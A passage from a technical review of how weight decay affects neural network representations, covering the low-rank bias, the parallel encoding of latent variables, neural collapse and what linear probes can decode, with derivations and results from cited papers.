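| One matrix, λ′ = 0.5 | 3.33, 1.33, 0.2 | 3 |
| Product of two matrices, λ′ = 0.5 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 | 2 |

The training steps show why weight decay can bring a product of two weights to zero but not a single weight. For a single weight w, the loss raises w at rate s − w and the penalty lowers it at rate λ′w. As w approaches zero, the penalty's effect vanishes while the loss still raises w at a rate close to s, so w stays above zero. For a product of two equal factors a = b, the loss raises each factor at rate (s − a²)a and the penalty lowers it at rate λ′a. When a is small, both rates are roughly proportional to a, so a small factor grows if s exceeds λ′ and otherwise shrinks to zero.

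Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, checked this by training two 5 × 5 matrices to match singular values from 0.2 to 1. As they raised the penalty, each singular value fell linearly and reached zero once the penalty equaled that singular value's original size.

### More than two layers

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state the general result for a product of L matrices. If the layers are wide enough, the smallest sum of squared norms is

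L · Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L),

where σᵢ are the singular values of the product. For L = 2 this is twice the nuclear norm. For the target above, the terms σ^(2/L) are as follows:

| Layers | σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 0.3 | Share of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 24% |

As the number of layers L grows, every nonzero singular value contributes close to 1, and the sum approaches the rank. In a deep linear network, weight decay therefore penalizes a weak direction almost as much as a strong one, and removing weak directions entirely reduces the penalty most. With more than two layers, however, the penalty is not convex in the product of the weight matrices, so gradient descent may miss the solution with the lowest penalty.

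The theorem covers only linear networks. For networks with nonlinear activations, Ledent and colleagues cite results showing that, under specific conditions, the layers' activations approach a common "bottleneck rank", the smallest dimension that can represent the data.

Weight decay can lower the rank of a network's weights even when the network fits its data poorly. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) trained small networks on 1,000 random inputs labeled by a rapidly oscillating function. As they increased the weight decay strength λ, the largest singular value accounted for more of each weight matrix on average, even when the network misclassified many inputs. A network with low-rank weights therefore may not have learned the variables behind its data.

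### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of this kind. In each attention head, the key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q affect the output only through their product W_KᵀW_Q, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. The value matrix W_V and the projection P affect it only through PW_V, which determines what information passes between tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the local minima of the L2-penalized loss correspond to those of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product.

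Language models stop training long before they reach a minimum, so the speed of the effect matters. Let D = AᵀA − BBᵀ, which is zero for the cheapest pair. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss changes AᵀA and BBᵀ by the same amount, and these changes cancel in D. Only the penalty's contribution remains:

dD/dt = −2λ′D.

D therefore shrinks exponentially, whatever the loss is. When D reaches zero, the L2 penalty equals the nuclear-norm penalty. Without the L2 penalty, D keeps its initial value.

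This calculation does not cover AdamW, but Kobayashi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-layer transformer trained with it. D shrank faster with stronger weight decay, and the rank of the products fell. Stronger weight decay also lowered the rank in a vision transformer and in language models with 125 million parameters. In the pretrained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, the paired matrices were almost balanced and the two penalties were nearly equal, so the L2 penalty had come to act as a nuclear-norm penalty. This does not show that the products had low rank, because balanced matrices can have any rank. Han and colleagues found that the usual λ = 0.1 leaves these products near full rank in larger language models.

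To test whether low rank helps, Kobayashi and colleagues also set the weight decay of attention layers separately from that of the feed-forward layers. With feed-forward decay at 0.25, test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 at λ = 0.1 and 11.58 at λ = 0.25. They conclude that some rank reduction helps language modeling and too much hurts it. The harm is small, since perplexity at λ = 0.25 was still slightly better than without attention decay, and the standard errors were about 0.03. Weight decay changes more than the rank, so we cannot conclude from this comparison that low rank caused the harm.

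### Why small batches lower the rank

A nonlinearity separates most weight matrices from the next one, so they do not combine into a single product. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) uses a different argument to bound the rank of every weight matrix in a network, including these.

In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the outer product of two vectors, the error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input. Such a matrix has rank one, so the gradient G from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Each step of stochastic gradient descent with an L2 penalty shrinks the weights by the factor 1 − ηλ′ and subtracts ηG. Following the weights back over n steps gives

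W_T = (1 − ηλ′)ⁿ W_{T−n} − η Σⱼ (1 − ηλ′)^(j−1) G_{T−j}, with j from 1 to n.

The sum has rank at most nB, and the term with the old weights shrinks exponentially as n grows. The weights are therefore mostly a mixture of recent updates. If their norm settles down, W lies within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B ln(2/ε) / (ηλ′).

For convolutional layers, this is multiplied by the number of image patches to which the layer applies its filter.

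The bound predicts lower rank for smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. It also predicts that batch size and learning rate have no such effect without weight decay (λ = 0). Galanti and colleagues confirmed these predictions in several architectures trained on small images, including ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. At λ = 0, batch size hardly affected the rank.

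The numerical bound is far too loose to explain the ranks that Galanti and colleagues measured. With a batch of 128, η = 0.1, λ′ = 0.0005 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, it allows a rank of 13.6 million. To bring the bound below the width of a 10,000-unit layer, they used batches of six and ε = 0.3. The argument also fails for Adam, which rescales the gradient unevenly and so generally destroys the low rank of the updates.

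*Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024) derives a much smaller rank from a stronger assumption. It considers a network with one hidden layer and one output, trained until the penalized gradient is zero on every possible batch. Swapping one example in a batch for another leaves the gradient at zero, so all examples must have the same loss gradient g. Since g + λ′V = 0, the first-layer matrix V equals −g/λ′, which has rank one. If the batch gradients are only smaller than ε, V lies within 2Bε/λ′ of a rank-one matrix, where B is the batch size. For B = 32 and λ′ = 0.0001, that distance is 640,000ε, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the gradients are almost zero.

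Experiments on regression networks also suggest that weight decay has to be strong enough to lower the rank of the weights. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), low-rank weights aligned with the features appeared at λ = 0.001 but not at 0.0001 or below. The noise component of the features shrank even without weight decay, but weight decay made it shrink in earlier layers too.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also use the fading of old weights to explain model merging. The rows of a first-layer matrix are combinations of training inputs plus what remains of the initial weights W₀. For an input x′ orthogonal to all training inputs, the layer's output therefore starts at W₀x′ and is multiplied by 1 − ηλ′ at each step, so it goes to zero. Two networks trained on mutually orthogonal inputs hardly respond to each other's data, so adding their weights should give one network that performs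 both tasks. This worked in the experiments, except when weight decay was too weak or the two tasks shared their inputs.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori attribute this success to low rank, but their proof for one hidden layer uses only the decay of the initial weights W₀ and the fact that updates are combinations of training inputs. As W₀ decays, the network also gradually loses the random features that let a probe succeed on an untrained network.

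### An autoencoder that counts dimensions

Extra linear layers can make the low-rank effect strong enough to measure the dimension of a dataset. Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, studied data from physical systems whose states lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface of lower dimension than the measurements. An autoencoder compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Zeng and colleagues inserted several square linear layers before the code and trained the whole network with AdamW. A chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, so the extra layers don't expand what the network can compute, but they change which solution training finds. Zeng and colleagues then estimated the dimension by counting the clearly nonzero singular values of the code's covariance.

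With both the extra layers and weight decay, the singular values after the fifth fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ on five-dimensional noise placed in a 20-dimensional space. With weight decay alone, the network behaved much like an ordinary autoencoder, which used all its dimensions. The extra layers alone produced a much smaller drop after the fifth value.

The method also worked on curved manifolds. One test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. Earlier analyses had put the dimension of its long-term states at 8 for a domain of length 22. The table compares the autoencoder with two standard estimators.

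| Data | Accepted dimension | Multiscale SVD | Levina–Bickel | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system wrapped on a spiral | 3 | 2 | 2.09 | 3 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length 22 | 8 | 6–8 | 3.99 | 8 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length 44 | 18 | 8–20 | 7.00 | 18 |

At length 22, the estimate stayed correct for a wide range of λ values and numbers of linear layers, with reconstruction errors similar to those of ordinary autoencoders. It failed when there were no extra layers or when both kinds of regularization were very strong.

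Zeng and colleagues explain the combined effect of extra layers and weight decay by analyzing a linear autoencoder. With n extra layers, the weights approach a low-rank solution at a rate proportional to n + 2. Gradient descent alone leaves the weights unchanged along some directions in weight space, but weight decay shrinks them along these directions too.

### From low rank to linear decodability

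The autoencoder's code keeps as many coordinates as the data need, but these may not be the latent variables. One test case was a path covering the surface of a torus, a ring shape on which two angles, θ and φ, specify each point. The code had three dimensions, because the surface does not fit into two without tearing or overlapping. To decode both angles as points on circles, a linear probe must recover cos θ, sin θ, cos φ and sin φ. These four functions are linearly independent, so they cannot all be linearly decodable from three dimensions. A fourth dimension could make them decodable, but the pressure toward low rank removes it.

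The rank of the weights also doesn't determine which variables the network keeps. In the example with singular values 5, 2 and 0.3, suppose the inputs are three independent latent variables and the target multiplies them by 5, 2 and 0.3 respectively. With λ′ = 0.5, the hidden layer between the two matrices keeps the first two variables and loses the third, so a probe decodes the first two perfectly and the third not at all, even though the third affects the correct output. The network keeps the variables that reduce the loss most, which may not be the ones a researcher is interested in.

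Low rank also doesn't guarantee that each retained variable has one direction. Suppose the earlier four images, with position p and color c, reach a layer as mutually orthogonal vectors. One rank-two matrix maps them to (p, c), the flat square in which both variables are decodable and parallel. Another maps them to (p, p × c), which is also a flat square, and position is still perfectly decodable from the first coordinate. But moving an object from left to right now shifts the representation by (2, 2) if it is red and by (2, −2) if it is blue. The parallelism score for position is 0 because these shifts are at right angles, and color is no longer linearly decodable.

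Both matrices have singular values 2 and 2, so a penalty on this matrix is the same for both. Which one the network learns depends only on the task and the other layers.

Low-rank weights limit what a probe can read before a nonlinearity, but the nonlinearity can remove that limit. If a layer receives the flat square (p, c), four rectified linear units can compute max(0, ±p ± c − 1), one for each combination of signs. Each unit is active for exactly one image, so the representation again consists of four orthogonal vectors and a probe can decode every split, even though the weight matrix has rank two.

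### Is low rank needed for generalization?

There are theoretical reasons to think that low rank helps networks generalize. Chen and colleagues show that, for a network with m hidden units, n inputs and N training examples, low rank improves the bound on the generalization error from order √(mn/N) to √((m + n)/N), leaving out logarithms. With m = n = 1,000, the bound shrinks about 22-fold. But this bound shows only that low rank is enough for a better guarantee. Networks of high rank may generalize just as well, so we can't assume that every successful network has low rank.

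Galanti and colleagues found that their networks generalized slightly better when smaller batches lowered the rank of the weights, but they call low rank "probably not necessary for generalization". Batch size also affects training in other ways, so the slight improvement may have another cause.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, replaced ordinary weight decay with a step that subtracts about the same amount from every singular value of each weight matrix. They measured the effective rank, which equals r when a matrix has r equal nonzero singular values and is lower when a few of them are much larger than the rest. In a language model with 257 million parameters, using this step at a strength of 0.7 reduced the effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay. It also made predictions on new text slightly worse, raising the validation loss by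 1.10%.

When 60% of the training labels were replaced at random, however, the method improved accuracy on clean handwritten digits by up to 17.8 percentage points over ordinary weight decay, and the networks memorized fewer of the wrong labels. Low rank seems to help mainly when memorizing the training data would be harmful.

The clearest counterexamples come from Muon, an optimizer that sets all nonzero singular values of each update to one and so spreads learning over many directions. Andriianov and colleagues found that Muon produced weights of higher effective rank than Adam at the same weight decay of 0.1. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective rank of activations instead, in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Computed from squared singular values and averaged over layers, it was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39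 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 1.86 with Adam.

Ruan and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their last hidden layer for four new tasks, such as recognizing car models and types of land in satellite images. Muon's features matched or outperformed the others on all four. Higher rank therefore went together with equal or better linear decodability of categories that the networks had never learned to predict. However, the optimizers differ in more than rank, and Muon does not always do better. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon gave a lower validation loss than AdamW in small language models, but AdamW did better in a small vision transformer trained with the same budget.

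## Does the lowest-norm solution give each latent variable its own direction?

A rank-two layer can arrange the four images of the colored object as (p, c) or as (p, p × c), and only the first arrangement gives position a single direction. Wang and colleagues prove that an L2 penalty leads to the first arrangement if the network's task is to output p and c. Their theorem covers any number of binary variables and gives a parallelism score of exactly 1 for any positive penalty that is not too strong. But the theorem requires the labels to be the latent variables themselves, and it describes the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach.

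### The theorem

The network has one hidden layer and computes W₂φ(W₁x + b). The nonlinearity φ is at first the rectified linear unit, φ(z) = max(0, z). The training set has P examples, each with an input xᵢ and a vector yᵢ of d labels equal to +1 or −1. The loss is

E = Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − W₂φ(W₁xᵢ + b)‖² + λ₁(‖W₁‖² + ‖b‖²) + λ₂‖W₂‖².

Each layer has its own penalty, and the bias b counts as a weight. The theorem has four conditions:

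- The labels are the latent variables, and all 2ᵈ combinations of labels occur equally often.
- The inputs are either whitened, meaning that they are orthogonal vectors of length 1, or target-aligned, meaning roughly that they vary at least as much with the labels as with anything else.
- The hidden layer has at least 2d units.
- The product λ₁λ₂ is positive and below a threshold that depends on the data.

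Every global minimum of E then has a parallelism score of 1. Several examples may share the same labels and have similar inputs. The main requirement is that the sum of an example's inner products with the members of its class is the same for every example. The hidden layer then gives all examples of a class the same representation.

### Why the square costs less

Suppose the inputs are the four orthogonal vectors, one per image, and the labels are p and c. The inputs have a parallelism score of 0. Two different hidden layers can fit the labels exactly. A memorizing layer has one unit per image, with activation a for that image and 0 for the others. A square layer has one unit each for "right", "left", "red" and "blue", with activation a for the two images that match.

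The penalty depends on how much weight each layer needs. If a unit must take the values h₁ to h₄ on the four images before the nonlinearity, the smallest possible sum of its squared incoming weights, including the bias, is

h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + h₄² − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)²/5.

The subtracted term is the reduction due to the bias, which acts on all images at once. A unit for one image contributes a² − a²/5 = 0.8a² to the squared norm, and a unit for two images contributes 2a² − 4a²/5 = 1.2a². The second image adds 0.4a², half as much as the first.

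The square's readout also has a smaller norm. To output position, it needs a weight of 1/a on "right" and −1/a on "left", and color needs two more such weights. The memorizing layer needs a weight of ±1/a on each of its four units for each label.

| | Incoming weights | Readout weights | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing layer | 3.2a² | 8/a² | 10.1 |
| Square layer | 4.8a² | 4/a² | 8.8 |

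The last column uses the best value of a for each layer. An equal penalty on both layers therefore favors the square. Without a bias, both totals would be 11.3, so in this example the penalty favors the square only because the network has a bias.

With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01, the activation a at the minimum is 0.95, which gives these representations:

| Image | "right" | "left" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
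| red, right | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| blue, right | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| red, left | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| blue, left | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

Moving the object from left to right shifts the representation by (0.95, −0.95, 0, 0), whatever its color. The four points form a square in the four-dimensional space.

### From weights to a convex problem

A wide layer allows infinitely many arrangements, so comparing two of them doesn't prove that either has the lowest norm. Wang and colleagues rule out the others by rewriting the problem in terms of different unknowns.

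First, they eliminate the weights. Let hₖ be the pattern of unit k, meaning the list of its P values on the training inputs before the nonlinearity. For any set of patterns, the cheapest incoming weights have a known cost, and finding the best readout is a ridge regression with a known minimum. The loss becomes

E = λ₁ Σₖ hₖᵀK_X⁺hₖ + λ₂ tr[(λ₂I + K)⁻¹K_Y].

K_X contains the inner products between inputs, each extended by a constant 1 for the bias, and K_X⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. K_Y contains the inner products between label vectors. The kernel K = Σₖ φ(hₖ)φ(hₖ)ᵀ contains the inner products between representations. The parallelism score depends only on these inner products between representations.

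Next, Wang and colleagues describe the layer by the distribution of its patterns. E depends only on how much of each pattern the layer contains, not on the order of the units. They allow any positive distribution, including continuous ones. The first term of E is linear in this distribution. The second term is a convex function of K, which is also linear in the distribution. The problem is therefore convex in the distribution (though not in the weights), so any solution that passes a local test is a global minimum.

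The local test asks whether adding a little of some pattern h would lower the loss. The loss changes at the rate

λ₁hᵀK_X⁺h − λ₂φ(h)ᵀ(λ₂I + K)⁻¹K_Y(λ₂I + K)⁻¹φ(h),

which is the cost of the incoming weights minus the improvement in fit. At a minimum, this rate is zero for every pattern in use and nonnegative for every other pattern.

The last step is to find which patterns pass. Replacing negative values in h with zero leaves a rectified unit's activations unchanged and, for whitened inputs, lowers the penalty, so only nonnegative patterns matter. Let vᵢ list the values of label i across the examples, and let **1** be a list of ones. Wang and colleagues show that every pattern in use at a minimum is a multiple of **1** + vᵢ or **1** − vᵢ for some label i. Each is active for exactly the examples with one value of one label, like the unit for "right". Each label has two such patterns, so the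 network needs at least 2d units.

For whitened inputs, the resulting kernel is

K = b*(d **11**ᵀ + K_Y), with b* = √[(λ₂/λ₁)(P + 1)/(P(P + 2))] − λ₂/P.

In the four-image example, the inner product is 4b* for an image with itself, 2b* for two images that share position or color, and 0 for two that share neither. The term d **11**ᵀ adds the same constant to every inner product, which does not affect the differences between representations. Apart from this constant, the representations have the same geometry as the labels, a cube with one axis per variable. The kernel is the same at every global minimum, although the layer can divide the patterns among its units in many ways.

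After mean-centering, this kernel equals b* times the kernel of the mean-centered labels, so the labels account for all of the representation's variance and the reverse R² is 1. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues came close to a reverse R² of 1 with strong weight decay. The first-layer weights have rank d + 1, however wide the layer is.

### The threshold for λ

The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ enter the kernel only through the scale b*, and the parallelism score does not depend on scale. As long as b* is positive, changing λ makes the cube larger or smaller but leaves its shape intact. The representation exists if

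(λ₂/λ₁)(P + 1)/(P(P + 2)) > λ₂²/P², or equivalently λ₁λ₂ < P(P + 1)/(P + 2).

For four examples the limit is 10/3. Above that, even the best pattern adds more to the weight penalty than it takes off the fitting error, so all weights are zero at the minimum. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would give a needlessly strict limit of 0.3.)

The network's output for a label of +1 also follows from the kernel. It is 1 − √[λ₁λ₂(P + 2)/(P(P + 1))], which falls from 1 to 0 as the penalty approaches the threshold. For the four images:

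| λ₁ = λ₂ | b* | Output for a label of +1 | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.454 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.945 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.452 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 2 | none (the formula gives −0.044) | 0 | undefined |

At λ = 1.8 the score is perfect even though the network's output is nearly zero, because the score does not depend on the length of the shifts. A little noise in the activations would hide the variables, so a high parallelism score does not show that the penalty is harmless.

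These values of λ are not comparable to the usual weight decay settings, because the loss sums the errors over all examples. If it averaged them, the limit on λ₁λ₂ would be (P + 1)/(P(P + 2)), or about 1/P. With both penalties at 0.1, the representation would vanish at around 100 examples. The threshold is this low because the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, so the network needs separate weights for each one.

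The theorem does not apply at λ = 0. The memorizing layer and the square layer both have zero loss there, so the result of training depends on the initial weights and the optimizer. The best solution's score is therefore 1 for any tiny positive penalty but can take many values when there is no penalty.

Both penalties have to be positive for weight decay to distinguish the square from the memorizing layer. If λ₂ is zero, we can halve W₁ and b and double W₂, which reduces the penalty without changing the output of a rectified network. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as we like for both layers.

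Regression networks show a similar jump. In neural regression collapse, the last-layer representation shrinks to as many dimensions as the network has targets. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports no collapse without weight decay and a rapid onset just above zero. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) explains this with a simplified model that treats each example's representation as freely adjustable and has infinitely many global minima without regularization.

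However, a tiny λ can have little effect in a training run of limited length, because it changes the weights too slowly. This may be why the networks in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* developed low-rank weights only when weight decay was strong enough.

### Inputs for which parallelism fails

The condition on the inputs compares how strongly different patterns appear across the training set. One pattern is constant, d patterns are the labels, and the rest are combinations such as the exclusive-or. Let c₀, c_Y and cⱼ be the corresponding eigenvalues of K_X. Inputs are target-aligned if

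c₀ > c_Y ≥ cⱼ > 0.

Whitened inputs meet this condition, with c₀ = P + 1 and all other eigenvalues equal to 1. For target-aligned inputs, the size of the cⱼ does not affect the optimal kernel.

The bent square shows what happens outside this range. Suppose the inputs for the four images are (p/2, c/2, δ(p × c)/2). The eigenvalues are 4 for the constant, 1 for each label and δ² for the exclusive-or, so the theorem guarantees a flat hidden square for any positive δ up to 1. The smallest sums of squared weights for the square layer and the memorizing layer are equal at δ = 2. At δ = 3, they are 8.94 for the square layer and 8.69 for the memorizing layer, so the square layer is no longer the lowest-norm solution. The memorizing layer has to use the exclusive-or coordinate to single out one image, and small weights are enough when that coordinate is large.

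So the same penalty can encourage or discourage parallel directions, depending on the set of inputs. Wang and colleagues describe this as a competition between the parts of the input that vary with the labels and the parts that don't. This competition doesn't occur in a linear network, because its hidden representation is built only from the parts aligned with the labels.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on randomly sampled input geometries. The parallelism score was close to 1 when the inputs were more aligned with the labels than whitened inputs are. Whitened inputs are therefore a borderline case, even though they don't indicate which variables the network will have to output. The researchers suggest that whitened inputs help because the hidden layer can rearrange them freely.

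### Other networks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already observed parallel directions in simulations. The theorem explains why they arise in one class of networks, and Wang and colleagues checked it in their own simulations. With whitened inputs, gradient descent reduced the training loss to about zero and brought the parallelism score close to 1. The hidden kernel matched the predicted one across different numbers of labels and of examples per class.

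They then extended the proof to two families of nonlinearities, though only in the limit of very many hidden units. The first family is zero for negative inputs and grows at most proportionally for positive ones, like the rectified linear unit and the hard sigmoid. The second consists of odd functions that level off, such as tanh, and includes the linear function. For the second family, with a slope of 1 at zero and whitened inputs, the scale is

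b* = √[λ₂/(λ₁P)] − λ₂/P,

so the threshold is λ₁λ₂ < P, which is 4 instead of 10/3 for the four images.

In the first family, each unit responds to one value of one label. In the second, the patterns can rotate freely within the space that the labels span, so a unit typically responds to a mixture of labels. Each variable has its own direction in both families, but it has its own units only in the first. A researcher who looked only at single units could therefore miss parallel directions in a tanh network.

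The labels may also differ in scale. If one label takes the values ±2 and another ±1, the cube becomes a box with unequal sides, and the score is still 1.

The result is weaker for deeper networks. For whitened inputs and very small penalties, Wang and colleagues construct a solution in which every hidden layer has parallel directions. They prove that this solution is a strict local minimum, but the problem is no longer convex, so a lower minimum may exist. Their simulated deep networks reached a score near 1 in the last hidden layer, and their recurrent networks did so at the last time step.

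### What the theorem leaves out

The most restrictive condition is that the labels are the latent variables. If the network must also output the exclusive-or of position and color, the hidden representation cannot remain a flat square, because no linear readout can compute the exclusive-or from one. The parallelism score then falls below 1. Low-norm weights preserve the arrangement of the labels and do not find the latent variables on their own, so the latent variables have parallel directions if the labels already do. The balance condition also excludes correlated variables, as when most objects on the right are red.

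The theorem concerns only the training examples. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the response to a new input, which shows that a network trained on whitened inputs generalizes very little. If a fifth image is orthogonal to the four training images, only the bias contributes to its hidden activations. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01, all four hidden units then have an activation of 0.38, and the network outputs 0 for both labels. A probe therefore cannot read the position of such an image, even though the directions are perfectly parallel on the training set. For a probe to work on new images, the inputs must have structure that the theorem does not assume.

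The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches a global minimum. The convex problem is over distributions of patterns, whereas gradient descent changes a finite set of weights. Experiments with different nonlinearities suggest that this difference matters. At the minimum, tanh and rectified linear units both have a score of 1, at least in very wide networks. But *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that in practice tanh often leads to more parallel representations than rectified linear units do. Either the trained networks don't reach the minimum, or their tasks and inputs violate the theorem's conditions.

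### Alignment between weights, activations and gradients

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, describe the effect of regularization without assuming a particular task. They consider any layer that computes h_b = Wh_a. For each example, let g_b be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h_b. Three matrices then describe the layer's output:

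- E[h_b h_bᵀ], the directions in which the representation varies,
- E[g_b g_bᵀ], the directions to which the loss is sensitive,
- WWᵀ, the directions into which the weights write.

Their canonical representation hypothesis is that training makes these three matrices proportional to each other, and does the same for the corresponding matrices on the input side, E[h_a h_aᵀ], E[g_a g_aᵀ] and WᵀW. There are three pairs of matrices on each side, which gives six relations.

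Weight decay is essential to the derivation. One step of stochastic gradient descent on one example changes the weights by η(g_b h_aᵀ − λW). When the average change is zero, E[g_b h_aᵀ] = λW, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

E[g_b h_bᵀ] = λWWᵀ.

The single steps still fluctuate, and these fluctuations spread the representation while weight decay contracts it. If WWᵀ is also constant on average, the balance is

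E[‖h_a‖²] E[g_b g_bᵀ] = λ²WWᵀ.

At λ = 0, the right-hand sides are zero, so neither equation relates the weights to the gradients. For small λ, Ziyin and colleagues predict that the representation aligns well with the weights on the output side, but the other two output-side relations may take too long to form in practice.

Taken literally, the balance is too strict, because it requires the change to be zero on every example, not just on average. Then W = g_b h_aᵀ/λ, which has rank one. Chen and colleagues derived the same consequence from a similar assumption. Ziyin and colleagues give this as a main reason the hypothesis fails in real networks, especially in early layers, where the updates have high rank.

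The experiments measure alignment as the correlation between the entries of two matrices. In a ResNet-18 trained to classify small photographs, all six relations held well in the last two layers, with correlations above 0.7 early in training. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved alignment, and better-aligned layers had lower-rank representations. A transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on web text, only partly followed the hypothesis. In its first two layers, the eigenvalues of the representation and gradient matrices were related by power laws with exponents of about 3 and 2 instead of being proportional.

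If the hypothesis holds, the representation does not vary in directions that have no effect on the loss. Most of the variance then comes from what the task requires, but the directions that encode it need not be parallel. Ziyin and colleagues prove that for a classifier that fits its labels exactly, and whose output gradients are equally strong and uncorrelated across classes, the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse, where all examples of a class share one representation and the representations of different classes are orthogonal. If "red, right" and the other three combinations are separate classes, their representations are the four orthogonal vectors, which have a parallelism score of 0.

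Once we subtract the mean, the flat square in the network of Wang and colleagues also satisfies the input-side relations of the readout. The representation varies equally along "right minus left" and "red minus blue", which are the only two directions the readout uses. The relations therefore hold both when the labels name the combinations, which gives a parallelism score of 0, and when they name the separate variables, which gives a score of 1.

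## When does stronger weight decay make a variable unreadable?

A network that has to report only an object's color can ignore its position. Representing position doesn't increase the training loss, but it takes extra weight, which weight decay penalizes. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all red objects end up with the same representation, and no probe can tell where they are. Weight decay can also remove variables that the task does require, if they occur too rarely for the reduction in loss to outweigh the weight penalty.

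### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues discovered neural collapse in image classifiers in 2020. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, describe its three parts. The last-layer representations of all training examples of a class converge to their mean. The class means spread out until the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. Only the first part removes variables. Researchers measure this part with NC1, the variance within classes relative to the variance between class means, which is 0 for a fully collapsed layer. Papers compute NC1 in slightly different ways, so values can be compared only within a paper.

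The standard explanation uses the unconstrained features model, which treats each training example's last-layer representation as freely adjustable and penalizes its squared length. Suppose two examples of a class have representations h₁ and h₂, and we replace both with their mean h̄. The readout's output for h̄ is the average of the two old outputs. For a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the loss at this average is no higher than the average of the two old losses. The penalty falls, because

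½(‖h₁‖² + ‖h₂‖²) = ‖h̄‖² + ¼‖h₁ − h₂‖².

Any difference within a class therefore adds to the penalty without improving the fit. If there is no penalty, such differences can remain. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* gives the general form of the representations H that fit the correct outputs Y exactly with a full-rank readout W:

H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W)Z.

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. The first term is the same for all examples with the same correct output. The second term varies only in directions the readout ignores, and Z can be anything.

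### The proof for wide networks

Weight decay penalizes weights rather than representations, so this argument does not fully cover it. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that collapse also occurs under weight decay in some networks that end in at least two linear layers. It was the first proof that gradient descent makes each class's representations collapse in a deep network whose layers are all trained together.

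Let A be the last weight matrix and B the one before it, so the last-layer representation is h = Br for some input r. As we saw for products of two matrices, an L2 penalty makes the difference AᵀA − BBᵀ shrink exponentially, whatever the loss is. Once the difference reaches zero, h has no component that A maps to zero. If the network also fits its labels, so that Ah = y, then h = A⁺y, which is a single point for each class.

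In the proof, training has two phases. The network first fits the data, in time proportional to log(1/λ′). The last layers then become balanced, in time proportional to 1/λ′. Even a weak penalty therefore leads to collapse, but much later than a strong one.

The conditions are restrictive. The first layer needs at least as many units as there are training examples, and later layers can't be wider than the ones before them. The activation function must be smooth, the loss must be the squared error, and the initial weights must meet a further condition. Jacot and colleagues need additional assumptions and many linear layers to prove that the class means also become orthogonal. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, extra linear layers made the class means more orthogonal but had little effect on NC1.

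Súkeník and colleagues extended the theory to residual networks and transformers, whose layers add small changes to a running sum. Such a network can multiply a number by about eᵃ by multiplying it by 1 + a/L in each of L layers. The squared weights then add up to L(a/L)² = a²/L, which goes to zero as L grows. A very deep network can therefore move its representations almost anywhere with little weight penalty, as the unconstrained features model assumes. They prove that the global minima of the penalized loss approach full collapse as depth increases, but not that training reaches these minima. Their theorem also assumes that each input has only one correct label. They do not expect collapse in language-model pretraining, where the same text can continue in many ways.

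### What a collapsed layer still contains

If a network has learned to distinguish red from blue and its last layer has fully collapsed, the layer contains only two different vectors. A probe, linear or not, can then give only two different outputs. Its best prediction of a variable z is the average of z within each class, so

forward R² ≤ Var(E[z | class]) / Var(z).

If position is independent of color, this limit is 0. But if there are equally many red and blue objects, and 80% of the red ones and 20% of the blue ones are on the right, a probe can predict position from color alone with 80% accuracy and an R² of 0.36. A probe that does better than chance on a collapsed layer may therefore be decoding only the label.

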